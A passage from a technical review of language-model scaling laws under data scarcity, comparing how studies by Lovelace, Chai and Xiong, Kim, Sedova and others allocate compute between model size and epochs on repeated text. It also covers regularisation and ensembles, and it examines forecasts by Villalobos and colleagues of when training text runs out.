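| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Four-parameter penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.7 | 17.73 |

The largest model had the lowest loss in all three comparisons. Its lead was only 0.01 to 0.025 nats at 10^19 FLOPs, but 0.09 to 0.14 nats at twice that compute. Under the other two laws, part of the extra compute was used for more epochs, and the resulting models were worse than the ones trained with half as much compute.

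The perplexities look reliable. Lovelace and colleagues trained two of the winning configurations a second time, and perplexity changed by at most 0.04. The winners also had the best average score on 19 benchmark tasks, by 0.04 to 0.07 bits per byte, but one rerun's average differed from the original's by 0.06, so the benchmark results add little evidence.

This experiment did not test the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues. The effective-parameter law in the table has constants fitted to the new runs, and in that fit excess parameters lose practically none of their value, so its models are larger than those of the three-term law, whereas the original paper recommended smaller ones. With the original constants, the optimum for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs would be about 270 million parameters and 25 epochs. The trend in the table suggests that such a model would have done badly,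 but it was not among the runs.

The four-parameter law also went wrong at the largest budgets. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, its choice of 5 billion parameters and two epochs gave a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 17.73 that the 2.2-billion-parameter model reached with a third less compute. With 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOPs moved the optimum to 3 billion parameters and two epochs, and perplexity rose slightly, from 22.91 to 23.13. Both of these models had only about 0.2 TPP. The law's constants came from repeated runs with at most 500 million parameters, so it was extrapolating six- to tenfold. (These runs used the standard weight decay. With a strong one, larger budgets kept lowering the loss.)

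### What refitting the 2023 law changes

Lovelace and colleagues trace the older advice to the C4 constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these constants to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs rather than to their own one-epoch runs. Both sets of runs used C4, but with different tokenizers, preprocessing and training code.

The borrowed constants explain 71% of the variance in the 29 one-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99%, even when the two exponents are constrained to be equal. The effective-token and effective-parameter formulas had been compensating for much of the error from the borrowed constants. Adding these formulas raised R² on all 182 runs from 0.45 to 0.79 with the borrowed constants, but only from 0.86 to 0.93 with the refitted ones.

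Refitting also changed the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that excess parameters hardly lose value. Since only repeated tokens now lose much value, the law's optimal models are larger than those of the three-term law. Prabhudesai and colleagues' fit had also reversed the order of the two constants.

In the 25-billion-token check, the smaller model did reach a lower loss. A second fit by Lovelace and colleagues, to a slightly different selection of the same runs, suggests why. By its one-epoch constants, the best single-pass model for 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs has about 5.5 billion parameters and is trained at 51 TPP, so the 8.7-billion-parameter model would have been too large even with unlimited fresh text. By the same constants, the 6.3-billion-parameter model would have reached a loss about 0.005 nats lower than the larger model's if every token had been fresh.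 Its lower loss in the check is therefore not evidence that repetition favours smaller models.

The check doesn't clearly support the newer advice either. The constants from that second fit give these optima for 25 billion unique tokens:

| Law, refitted to the 2023 runs | Parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-term, repeats counted as fresh | 5.5 billion | 11 |
| One-parameter penalty | 5.6 billion | 11 |
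| Effective tokens and parameters | 6 billion | 10 |
| Four-parameter penalty | 8.6 billion | 7 |

Every law that allows for repetition puts the optimum at a larger model than the three-term law does, as Lovelace and colleagues argue. But the refitted effective-token law puts it at 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs, almost exactly where the original did. The four-parameter penalty puts it near the model that did worse, although it predicts a difference in loss of only 0.003 nats between the two models.

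Refitting therefore reverses the direction of the advice, measured from the best model size for a single pass. That size differs greatly between the two sets of runs. For fresh text at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the one-epoch constants give a best ratio of about 8 TPP on FineWeb and about 79 on the 2023 runs. The penalty for repetition is also much smaller in the 2023 runs. As a result, the four-parameter law gives opposite advice with the two sets of constants. With 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, its optimum is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs with the FineWeb constants, and about 240 million parameters and 28 epochs with the 2023 constants.

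The same difference explains why 59 epochs could be best for a 146-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. For that model, the one-parameter law gives a best epoch count of 75 with constants from the 2023 runs and 9 with constants from the FineWeb runs. The studies used different architectures and tokenizers, but no experiment has shown why repetition is so much less harmful in one than in the other. A developer should therefore fit the one-epoch law and the penalty to runs with their own training recipe before relying on these allocations.

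### Growing both together

Chai and Xiong fitted a three-term law to the one-epoch runs in their grid, combined it with their formula for excess loss, and looked for the lowest predicted loss at each amount of compute. Up to the point where loss stops improving, the best runs have 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, below the 25 that the same fit gives for fresh text. Parameter counts here exclude embeddings.

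If the ratio is held at a constant value τ, the split follows from two equations. The number of training tokens is D = RU = τN, so compute is C = 6τN², which gives

N = √(C/(6τ)) and R = τN/U = √(τC/6)/U

In the formulas, parameters and epochs both grow as the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles both. With τ = 20, 500 million unique tokens and 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, the formulas give 147 million parameters and 5.9 epochs. The fitted optimum is 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, because the best ratio has fallen to 16 tokens per parameter at that compute. The fitted exponents are 0.52 to 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 to 0.48 for epochs.

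The ratio stays close to its fresh-text value because the excess loss depends mainly on (R − 1)N/U, which changes little when a fixed compute budget is divided differently between model size and epochs. In the example above, doubling the model size and halving the epochs would lower this quantity only from 1.4 to 1.1. The four-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues puts more weight on repeats than on model size, so its optimal ratio moves much further from the fresh-text value.

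In the fit, extra compute stops helping at these points:

| Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10^18 |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million (largest in the grid) | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10^19 |

All three are close to the half-value epoch count for the same TPP. The ratio and the final epoch count hardly change, so the useful compute grows as the square of the unique text, U, and is roughly 10 × U² FLOPs.

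Up to these points, the exact split makes little difference. A developer who treated all repeated data as fresh would choose a model up to a fifth smaller and train it for more epochs. The predicted loss would be at most 0.002 bits per byte higher, no more than the noise between runs.

The flat surface also makes the end points hard to locate. Among the grid runs with about 0.5 billion unique tokens, the lowest measured loss came from training the largest model (361 million parameters) for four epochs. That model is more than twice the size of the fitted optimum. The fit's average error is also larger for about 0.5 billion tokens than for 1.5 billion (0.011 bits per byte compared with 0.002).

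### Where the three answers part

The recommended splits for 500 million unique tokens show how the disagreement grows with compute. The first column uses the original 2023 constants and the second the FineWeb constants:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Effective tokens and parameters | Four-parameter penalty | Grid fit with a nearly constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^18 | 117 million, 7 epochs | 206 million, 4 epochs | 164 million, 5 epochs |
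| 10^19 | 210 million, 16 epochs | 700 million, 5 epochs | no further gain |
| 2 × 10^19 | 270 million, 25 epochs | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | no further gain |

At the smallest budget, the second and third answers are nearly the same, since including embeddings would raise the parameter count from 164 million to about 210 million. Even by the four-parameter law, using the first answer would raise the loss by only about 0.025 nats. At the largest budget, the recommended models differ eightfold in size. The 25-billion-token check used about 15 × U² FLOPs, not far beyond the range where the answers agree, which helps explain why it distinguished them so poorly. The head-to-head runs used 40 to 80 × U² FLOPs.

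The four-parameter law also has a point where more compute stops helping. For 500 million tokens, that point is about 900 million parameters, 4.3 epochs and 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs. Chai and Xiong's fit puts it at a similar number of epochs but with a model only about a quarter as large, when parameters are counted the same way. Their grid contains no run below 5 TPP, while all three winners in the head-to-head runs were below 4. They acknowledge that larger models at lower ratios could bring further gains.

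Their own sweep on 1 billion unique tokens contains such models. Because its sizes and epoch counts both rise in steps of about two, many of its runs can be compared at nearly equal compute. Each cell gives the approximate number of parameters, without embeddings, and the measured loss in bits per byte:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 252 million: 1.035 | 127 million: 1.032 | 59 million: 1.051 | 31 million: 1.078 |
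| 6 × 10^18 | 511 million: 1.028 | 252 million: 1.007 | 127 million: 1.018 | 59 million: 1.044 |
| 1.2 × 10^19 | 1 billion: 1.006 | 511 million: 0.994 | 252 million: 0.999 | 127 million: 1.015 |
| 2.4 × 10^19 | 2 billion: 0.989 | 1 billion: 0.979 | 511 million: 0.993 | 252 million: 1.008 |
| 4.8 × 10^19 | – | 2 billion: 0.964 | 1 billion: 1.001 | 511 million: 1.025 |

Four epochs gave the lowest loss at every budget, so nearly all of the extra compute was best used to add parameters. The best ratio fell from about 31 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget to 2 at the largest. For this much text, a nearly constant ratio is therefore a reasonable guide only up to about 10^19 FLOPs. Loss also kept falling well past the point where the grid fit predicts it would stop, from 0.994 at 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs to 0.964 at four times that compute.

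The split matters more at the larger budgets. Halving the best model's size and doubling its epochs raised the loss by 0.005 bits per byte at 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs and by 0.038 at 4.8 × 10^19.

The tested epoch counts are so far apart that the true optimum could be anywhere from about three to six. Using finer groupings by compute, Chai and Xiong estimate that the best model size grew as C^0.70, which leaves some growth for the number of epochs. The sweep supports Lovelace and colleagues' view that most additional compute should go into larger models once text is scarce. It cannot show whether the best epoch count eventually falls, because testing that would require training a 4-billion-parameter model for two epochs, and the largest model in the sweep has 2 billion parameters.

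## What else changes the worth of repeated data

The laws so far predict a model's loss from its number of parameters, unique tokens and epochs. Two runs that match on all three can still reach very different losses, because developers also choose how to train the model and which text to repeat. Weight decay is probably the most important of these choices, and most of the earlier studies left it at its usual value or switched it off.

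### Weight decay and the learning rate

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their FineWeb runs at three higher settings of weight decay, with the same learning rate and batch size. At each setting they fitted the three-term law and the coefficient P, which sets how much each repeat adds to the loss. The last column applies the one-epoch fits to a model with 250 million parameters and 5 billion fresh tokens:

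| Weight decay | P | Loss on fresh text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (usual) | 0.0231 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 2.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.99 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.57 |

A weight decay of 1.0 cuts the penalty coefficient by about 70%, but it raises the loss by 0.14 nats when every token is fresh. At 3.0 the penalty almost disappears, but the loss on fresh text is 0.7 nats higher.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the text repeats. For the earlier example of a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the four-parameter law gives nearly equal losses after eight epochs, 3.21 nats at a setting of 0.1 and 3.20 at 1.0. After 16 epochs, the losses are 3.41 and 3.18. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the best epoch count from about 8 to about 13.

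If a developer divides compute between model size and epochs in the best way for each setting, a weight decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs with 250 million unique tokens, and at about 10^19 with 500 million. Lovelace and colleagues trained the configurations that the law recommended around and beyond these budgets:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
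|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 epochs | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.52 | 830 million, 4 epochs | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 epochs | 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 epochs | 16.63 |

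The predicted crossovers are roughly right. The advice to spend large budgets on huge models and very few epochs needs qualifying, because with strong weight decay the recommended number of epochs stayed between four and six, and the loss kept falling as compute grew.

The effective-token formula also fits better with strong weight decay. Among Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs, it explained 58% of the variance at the usual setting and 95% with a weight decay of 1.0, and the fitted saturation constant R* rose from 7.8 to 14. Muennighoff and colleagues had guessed that better regularisation would turn the rise in loss into a plateau, and up to 16 epochs it largely did.

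The learning-rate schedule also affects the worth of repeated data. Li and colleagues compared schedules that began lowering the rate at different points in training. Loss rose after fewer repeats when the decline began earlier, and a constant rate allowed the most repeats. They suggest that a model fits repeated passages more closely when its updates are small.

Chai and Xiong saw a similar effect in models with 45 million parameters. When the text repeated for eight epochs, the extra loss from repetition grew from 0.113 to 0.169 bits per byte while the learning rate fell over the last fifth of training. In other runs, half the training tokens came from a small subset repeated 32 times. These runs were worse than the eight-epoch runs at the midpoint but better at the end. A developer who ranks repetition plans by partial runs can therefore choose the wrong one.

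### Ensembles, and where "5.17 times" comes from

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss on 200 million tokens of web text could go if compute were unlimited. When they used the usual weight decay and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size, the best loss was 3.75 nats. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

When they tuned weight decay as well, the best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two larger sizes, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Larger models now always did better. With N in billions, the loss followed

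3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

These weight decay settings are stronger than they look next to Lovelace and colleagues' 1.0, because AdamW shrinks the parameters at each step by the learning rate times the weight decay. At the peak learning rate, the parameters shrink by 0.02% per step in Lovelace and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 1.0, and by 0.32% in Kim and colleagues' two largest models.

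Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged their scores for the next token. With 300-million-parameter members, the loss fell towards 3.34 as they added members, and three were enough to bring it below 3.43. Training the members for more epochs with less weight decay made each one worse alone but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues think members that overfit in different ways learn different features of the text.

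The figure of 5.17 comes from three extrapolations or interpolations:

1. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted the loss against the number of members and extrapolated to infinitely many.
2. They fitted these four limits against model size and extrapolated to infinitely large members, which gave a loss of 3.17.
3. They ran the usual recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens, tuned the model size and epochs each time, and drew a curve through the four best losses. The curve reaches 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, which is 5.17 times 200 million.

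So the multiple describes an ensemble that nobody can train. The best ensemble actually trained, with five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay was worth 2.09 times. The limits are also uncertain. The single-model limits varied by up to 0.02 nats with the random seed, and an error of that size in the 3.17 limit would change the multiple by about 0.35.

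The 5.17 multiple compares unique tokens under two methods of training, not effective tokens, because the baseline also repeats its text for as many epochs as help. A single pass would need even more fresh text than the baseline to reach the same loss.

The gain takes a great deal of compute. Under the paper's rule for ensemble members, each 1.4-billion-parameter model would train for 16 epochs. Training five of them would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, slightly more than training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

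However, the final model does not have to be large. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way. Even text from a single 300-million-parameter model helped a new model of the same size reach a loss of about 3.43.

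Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but that overstates the benefit of their method, because the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Extra weight decay did not help in this experiment.

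### Diffusion models

Prabhudesai and colleagues reported a much larger gain from changing what the model learns to predict. Their saturation constants are about 500 for masked diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. By the token formula, 100 epochs are then worth 91 epochs of fresh text for a diffusion model and 31 for an ordinary one. They attribute the gain to random masking, which hides different words on each pass over the same sentence. Diffusion models learn more slowly at first, so they overtake ordinary ones only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

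Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Super Data Learners*, also found that diffusion models gain from many more epochs than ordinary models do. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) then tested possible causes one by one and found that random masking mattered most. Ordinary models made similar gains with stronger weight decay or with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

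Some of the gap between 31 and 500 is therefore probably due to weak regularisation of the ordinary models. A fairer test would tune their weight decay, as Kim and colleagues did.

### Paraphrases and new tokens for old text

A developer can also change the text between passes. Qin and colleagues used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to write up to 16 new versions of each document, in styles such as a table or a list of frequently asked questions. They trained models once on the originals and paraphrases together and compared them with models that repeated the originals. Their fits give the most that each method can add, as a multiple of the unique tokens. At 20 unique tokens per parameter the limits are:

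| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 19 | 95 |
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 190 million | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |

Allowing for the uncertainty in the fits, paraphrasing is better below about 50 million parameters and repetition is better above about 190 million. More text per parameter favours repetition further. For a model with 600 million parameters, repetition is clearly better above about 8 unique tokens per parameter, and below that neither method is clearly better.

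The figure of 95 is a long extrapolation from 16 versions per document. The paraphrases may also contain knowledge that the originals lack, because the model that wrote them had trained on far more text. Qin and colleagues don't count the compute used to write the paraphrases. Generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations, some 40 times as many as training a 14-million-parameter model on it. For a 600-million-parameter model, training on the token takes about as many operations as generating it.

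The crossover may also depend on which model generates the text. Qin and colleagues tested only one generator, which was not much larger than their biggest models. Kim and colleagues' generated text helped a 300-million-parameter model a lot, even though it came from models trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

It takes less compute to keep the words and split them into tokens differently on each pass. Tokenizers usually merge short pieces of text into longer ones in the same way every time. Chai and Xiong used a known technique, BPE-dropout, to skip each merge with a probability of 5%. They trained 45-million-parameter models on about 100 million unique tokens, without weight decay, and tested all of them on normally tokenized text.

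Re-tokenising with random splits raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after 16. The ordinary model's loss had risen so much by 16 epochs, however, that the loss with random splits was still 0.064 higher than the ordinary model's after four. At least without weight decay, re-tokenising therefore limits the damage from heavy repetition but does not make the repetition worthwhile.

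### Repeating a small part of the text

The experiments in earlier sections mostly repeated a whole data set. In practice, some passages recur many times while the rest appear once, because the collection contains duplicates or developers favour certain sources.

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, showed early on how much repeating a small part of the training data can harm a model. They drew 10% of the training tokens from a small subset and kept the other 90% unique. When the subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only as well as one with 400 million.

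The damage was worst at intermediate numbers of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that a model needs little of its capacity to memorise a tiny subset and cannot memorise a very large one, but that a medium-sized one takes up much of its capacity. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky and colleagues (2026) varied both the size of the subset and the number of repeats, up to 20,000. They too found that repeating a moderate subset a moderate number of times can do more harm than repeating a larger subset less or a smaller one more.

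Chai and Xiong's results show that repeats do much less harm when they are spread evenly over the data. They trained models with 45 million parameters on 805 million tokens. In one design, half of those tokens came from a subset of 12.6 million, which each model saw 32 times. That left 415 million unique tokens and raised the loss by about 0.14 bits per byte compared with fresh text. Two epochs over 403 million tokens involve almost the same amounts of unique and repeated text, but by their formula would raise the loss by only about 0.004 bits per byte.

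A stricter comparison gave both designs the same number of unique tokens and the same number of repeats. In the first design, models saw a quarter of the 805 million tokens' worth of text twice, and in the second they saw a twelfth of it four times. The second design was worse in all 18 paired runs, by an average of 0.004 bits per byte. The difference is small, but in similar runs the first design was only about 0.004 worse than fresh text, so concentrating the repeats roughly doubled the penalty.

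Even when scaled by the repeated share of the training tokens, the formula for whole data sets overstates the measured harm from partial repetition about fourfold. The harm grew with that share to the power 1.63, so halving the share at the same subset z cuts the harm by two thirds. It grew only with about the square root of the subset's z. These figures cover up to 32 repeats, and beyond that the peaks that Hernandez and Chudnovsky found make any power law unreliable.

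### Spaced and consecutive repeats

The order of the text has the largest effect at equal counts. Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion unique tokens into blocks and trained models with 59 to 511 million parameters on them. Some models trained on all the blocks in the same order each epoch, some trained on them in a new order each epoch, and some trained on each block several times in a row before moving to the next.

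Shuffling the blocks changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte, while consecutive repeats raised it by up to 0.46. For comparison, training the 511-million-parameter model for eight spaced epochs instead of one lowered its loss by 0.10. One likely reason for the increase is that consecutive repeats add little new information, and the model last sees the early blocks long before training ends.

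The order of the repeats also makes a common test for overfitting unreliable. The test measures the gap between the loss on held-out text and the loss on training text. For the largest model after eight epochs, this gap was 0.10 bits per byte with spaced repeats and 0.005 with consecutive ones, although the consecutive run had the higher held-out loss. The small gap in the consecutive run meant that the model did poorly on both kinds of text.

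Most training programs already go through a whole data set before repeating it. The result matters more to developers who add sources in stages, because repeating a small source many times within one stage is closer to the harmful order.

### Code, prose, mathematics and encyclopedias

Some kinds of text lose their value sooner than others when repeated. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. Every source gave a lower loss after four epochs than after one. By 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Heavy repetition tended to raise the loss more for sources with more predictable words (r = −0.89 across the seven sources).

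Runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter showed the same contrast. Training for 12 epochs still beat training for one on web text, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte depending on model size, but was worse on code, by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

Li and colleagues found almost the reverse ranking when they mixed specialised text with fresh web text. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. It was higher for text with a lower loss, meaning text that models predict more accurately (r = −0.94). The points come from only four kinds of text, so the correlation may be weaker than it looks.

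They explain the pattern with a simplified linear model. With each pass, the model learns more of what is true in general but also fits more of the noise in the particular examples. The less noise there is, the longer the learning outweighs the fitting. This explains their results but not Chai and Xiong's, in which code, the most predictable source, suffered most.

The two experiments differ in ways that could reverse a ranking. Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time and measured how far the loss rose after its minimum. Li and colleagues trained on a mixture and measured how many passes gave the lowest loss, using over 100 training tokens per parameter and a constant learning rate. In their own test, a constant learning rate allowed more repeats than a falling one, so their best numbers of passes may be too high for developers who lower the learning rate in the usual way.

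Li and colleagues also fixed the share of specialised tokens and replaced unique ones with repeats. Going from one pass to four raised the loss on mathematics only slightly. On Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but more than two did a lot. This may be because mathematical texts reuse the same methods, so a smaller sample still covers most of them, whereas an encyclopedia states many facts only once, so a smaller sample loses some entirely. Repeating the mathematics data barely changed the loss on news and scientific papers, so the harm was mostly limited to mathematics.

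A single epoch limit for a whole training mixture is therefore too crude. In the same run, four passes over the data may do almost no harm for mathematics but considerable harm for Wikipedia.

### One scarce source in a large mixture

Far more repetition can help when the scarce text is a small part of the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. Their main experiments mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German. The best number of passes over the German text grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Experiments with French, Swahili and mathematical text gave similar results.

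With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the mixture was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters, so a share that worked for one model would be far too high or too low for another. At about 100 training tokens per parameter, however, both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data.

Sedova and colleagues attribute the high tolerance for repetition to the English text, which limits overfitting by supplying fresh tokens throughout training. In their law, every English token counts in full, and the exponential formula applies only to the German tokens. When the German text and its share of the mixture were held fixed, larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones.

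This does not contradict Chai and Xiong's finding that partial repetition was never measurably better than fresh text, because they compared repeats with more fresh text from the same source. Sedova and colleagues assumed that no more German was available, so the alternative to repeating it was more English. Twenty passes over a scarce source can be the best use of it even if most of the later passes are worth little.

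The difference from Li and colleagues' three to six passes is harder to explain. One possible reason is the repeated text's share of the training tokens. Five passes made up between an eighth and a half of Li and colleagues' training tokens, but 20 passes over the German text made up less than a tenth. Li and colleagues saw almost no effect when they varied the amount of unique text fourfold, so the repeated text's share can explain only part of the difference.

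When high-quality text is scarce, a developer can often get more text by lowering the quality threshold. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents with a quality filter and compared narrow selections with broader ones. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens, and models trained on it overfitted quickly. A selection from the top 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, and a selection from the top 10% gave the lowest loss after that. By 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% selection and 2.80 with the top 1%. The best filter therefore depends on how long the model will train, and a filter chosen in a short test will tend to be too strict for a long run.

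### Near-duplicates

All of these experiments count a token as unique if the exact passage occurs only once. Web collections also contain many passages that say the same thing in different words, such as news reports of one event or copies of a product description. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan et al., 2026) found that these near-duplicates can also cause overfitting, and that they act more like exact repeats as models get larger. Small models learn mostly from the wording, while larger ones pick up the meaning that the passages share.

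If so, the number of unique tokens in a data set depends on the size of the model trained on it. Where a small model gets 20 unique tokens per parameter, a large one may effectively get fewer, even when developers increase the text in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong held the ratio of unique text to parameters fixed, and the best epoch count on web text did not fall as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters. However, the makers of the collection used in those runs had already removed many near-copies, and the effect could still appear in larger models.

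The fall in the value of paraphrases is consistent with Kazdan and colleagues' result, since a paraphrase is a deliberate near-duplicate. But near-duplication can't fully explain the fall, because a paraphrase that acted exactly like a repeat would be worth as much as a repeat, and paraphrases were worth less than repeats for Qin and colleagues' larger models. The quality of the rewriting probably accounts for the rest.

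## Repeated data in forecasts of when text runs out

The value of repeated text matters most to developers who expect to use nearly all the text that exists. Forecasts of when that will happen compare the number of tokens the largest training run needs with the number that exist. The number needed depends on tokens per parameter (TPP), and the number of epochs determines how many training tokens the existing text can provide.

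### The largest run that a stock of text supports

A developer who trains for R epochs on U unique tokens at τ tokens per parameter needs a model with N = RU/τ parameters. Putting this and D = RU into C ≈ 6ND gives

C = 6(RU)²/τ

Suppose developers can find 100 trillion unique tokens and want 40 TPP, close to what Meta estimated for Llama 3.1. One epoch then supports a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs of training. Four epochs support 10 trillion parameters and 2.4 × 10^28 FLOPs. The compute rises sixteenfold because four times as many tokens also call for a model four times as large. The table gives the compute in FLOPs for the same stock at other settings:

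| Epochs | 20 TPP | 40 TPP | 100 TPP | 200 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 9.6 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| 8 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 9.6 × 10^28 | 3.8 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 6.0 × 10^29 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^29 |

The largest entry is 4,000 times the smallest, but compute is growing so fast that the two are only about five years apart. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from that level, they would reach 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs in early 2026 and 2.4 × 10^28 around the end of 2027. At that rate, doubling the epochs or the unique tokens postpones the shortage by about ten months, and doubling TPP brings it forward by about five months.

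### Discounting the repeats

The formula gives the compute that a run uses, which is more than the run is worth if repeats are worse than fresh text. When a repeated token replaces η fresh ones, the run matches a model of the same size trained on U[1 + η(R − 1)] fresh tokens. That training would take

fresh-text equivalent = C × [1 + η(R − 1)]/R

For four epochs on 100 trillion tokens at 40 TPP, the equivalent is 2.2 × 10^28 FLOPs if η is 0.9, roughly the value from the exponential formula, and 1.9 × 10^28 if η is 0.7. If the repeats are worthless, it is 6 × 10^27, the compute for one pass with the same 10-trillion-parameter model. So unless repetition does harm, the discount at four epochs is at most a factor of four, which is less than a year of growth.

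### The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues

Villalobos and colleagues published the best-known forecast in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, that the average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They consider 10 to 40% of this text good enough for training, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The 100 trillion in the example above is near the middle of that range.

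Villalobos and colleagues then allow for repetition. They read Muennighoff and colleagues' results as showing that training for many epochs can make a data set worth 3 to 15 times its size, but they lower the upper figure to 5 because few developers would train for that many epochs. In their summary of the paper, they estimate the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

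The demand forecast averages two projections. One extends the past growth of data sets, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from projected compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so D = √(20C/6), the run-size formula solved for tokens. In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Compute growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level would reach the same amount in mid-2028.

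If developers overtrain the largest models at five times the compute-optimal TPP, the stock of text runs out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOPs. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, it would have run out in 2025. That assumption is extreme for the largest models, because training at 2,000 TPP with Grok 4's compute would have taken about 400 trillion tokens.

The 2022 version forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues attribute their later date to two findings. Carefully filtered web text turned out to be as good as books and papers, which made the stock five times as large, and repetition added another factor of 2 to 5. If compute grows fivefold each year, repetition alone postpones the date by ten months to two years.

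The forecasts apply the same allowance for repeated data at every TPP, although repeats probably keep their value longer when TPP is high. Under Chai and Xiong's half-value formula, 5.5 epochs at 20 TPP are worth about 3.2 times the unique text, and 8 epochs at 100 TPP are worth about 4.6 times. Both multiples are within the forecasts' range of 2 to 5, so the allowance is reasonable if the results of small experiments hold for large models.

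Using up the text wouldn't stop progress at once, because developers could keep making models larger on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth up to about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. The C4 constants used in earlier sections give a limit of about 50 times as much compute. Under the three-term law, an infinitely large model would remove the size term, which is half of the loss above E at the optimum. An ordinary run would need about 50 times as much compute to get the same reduction.

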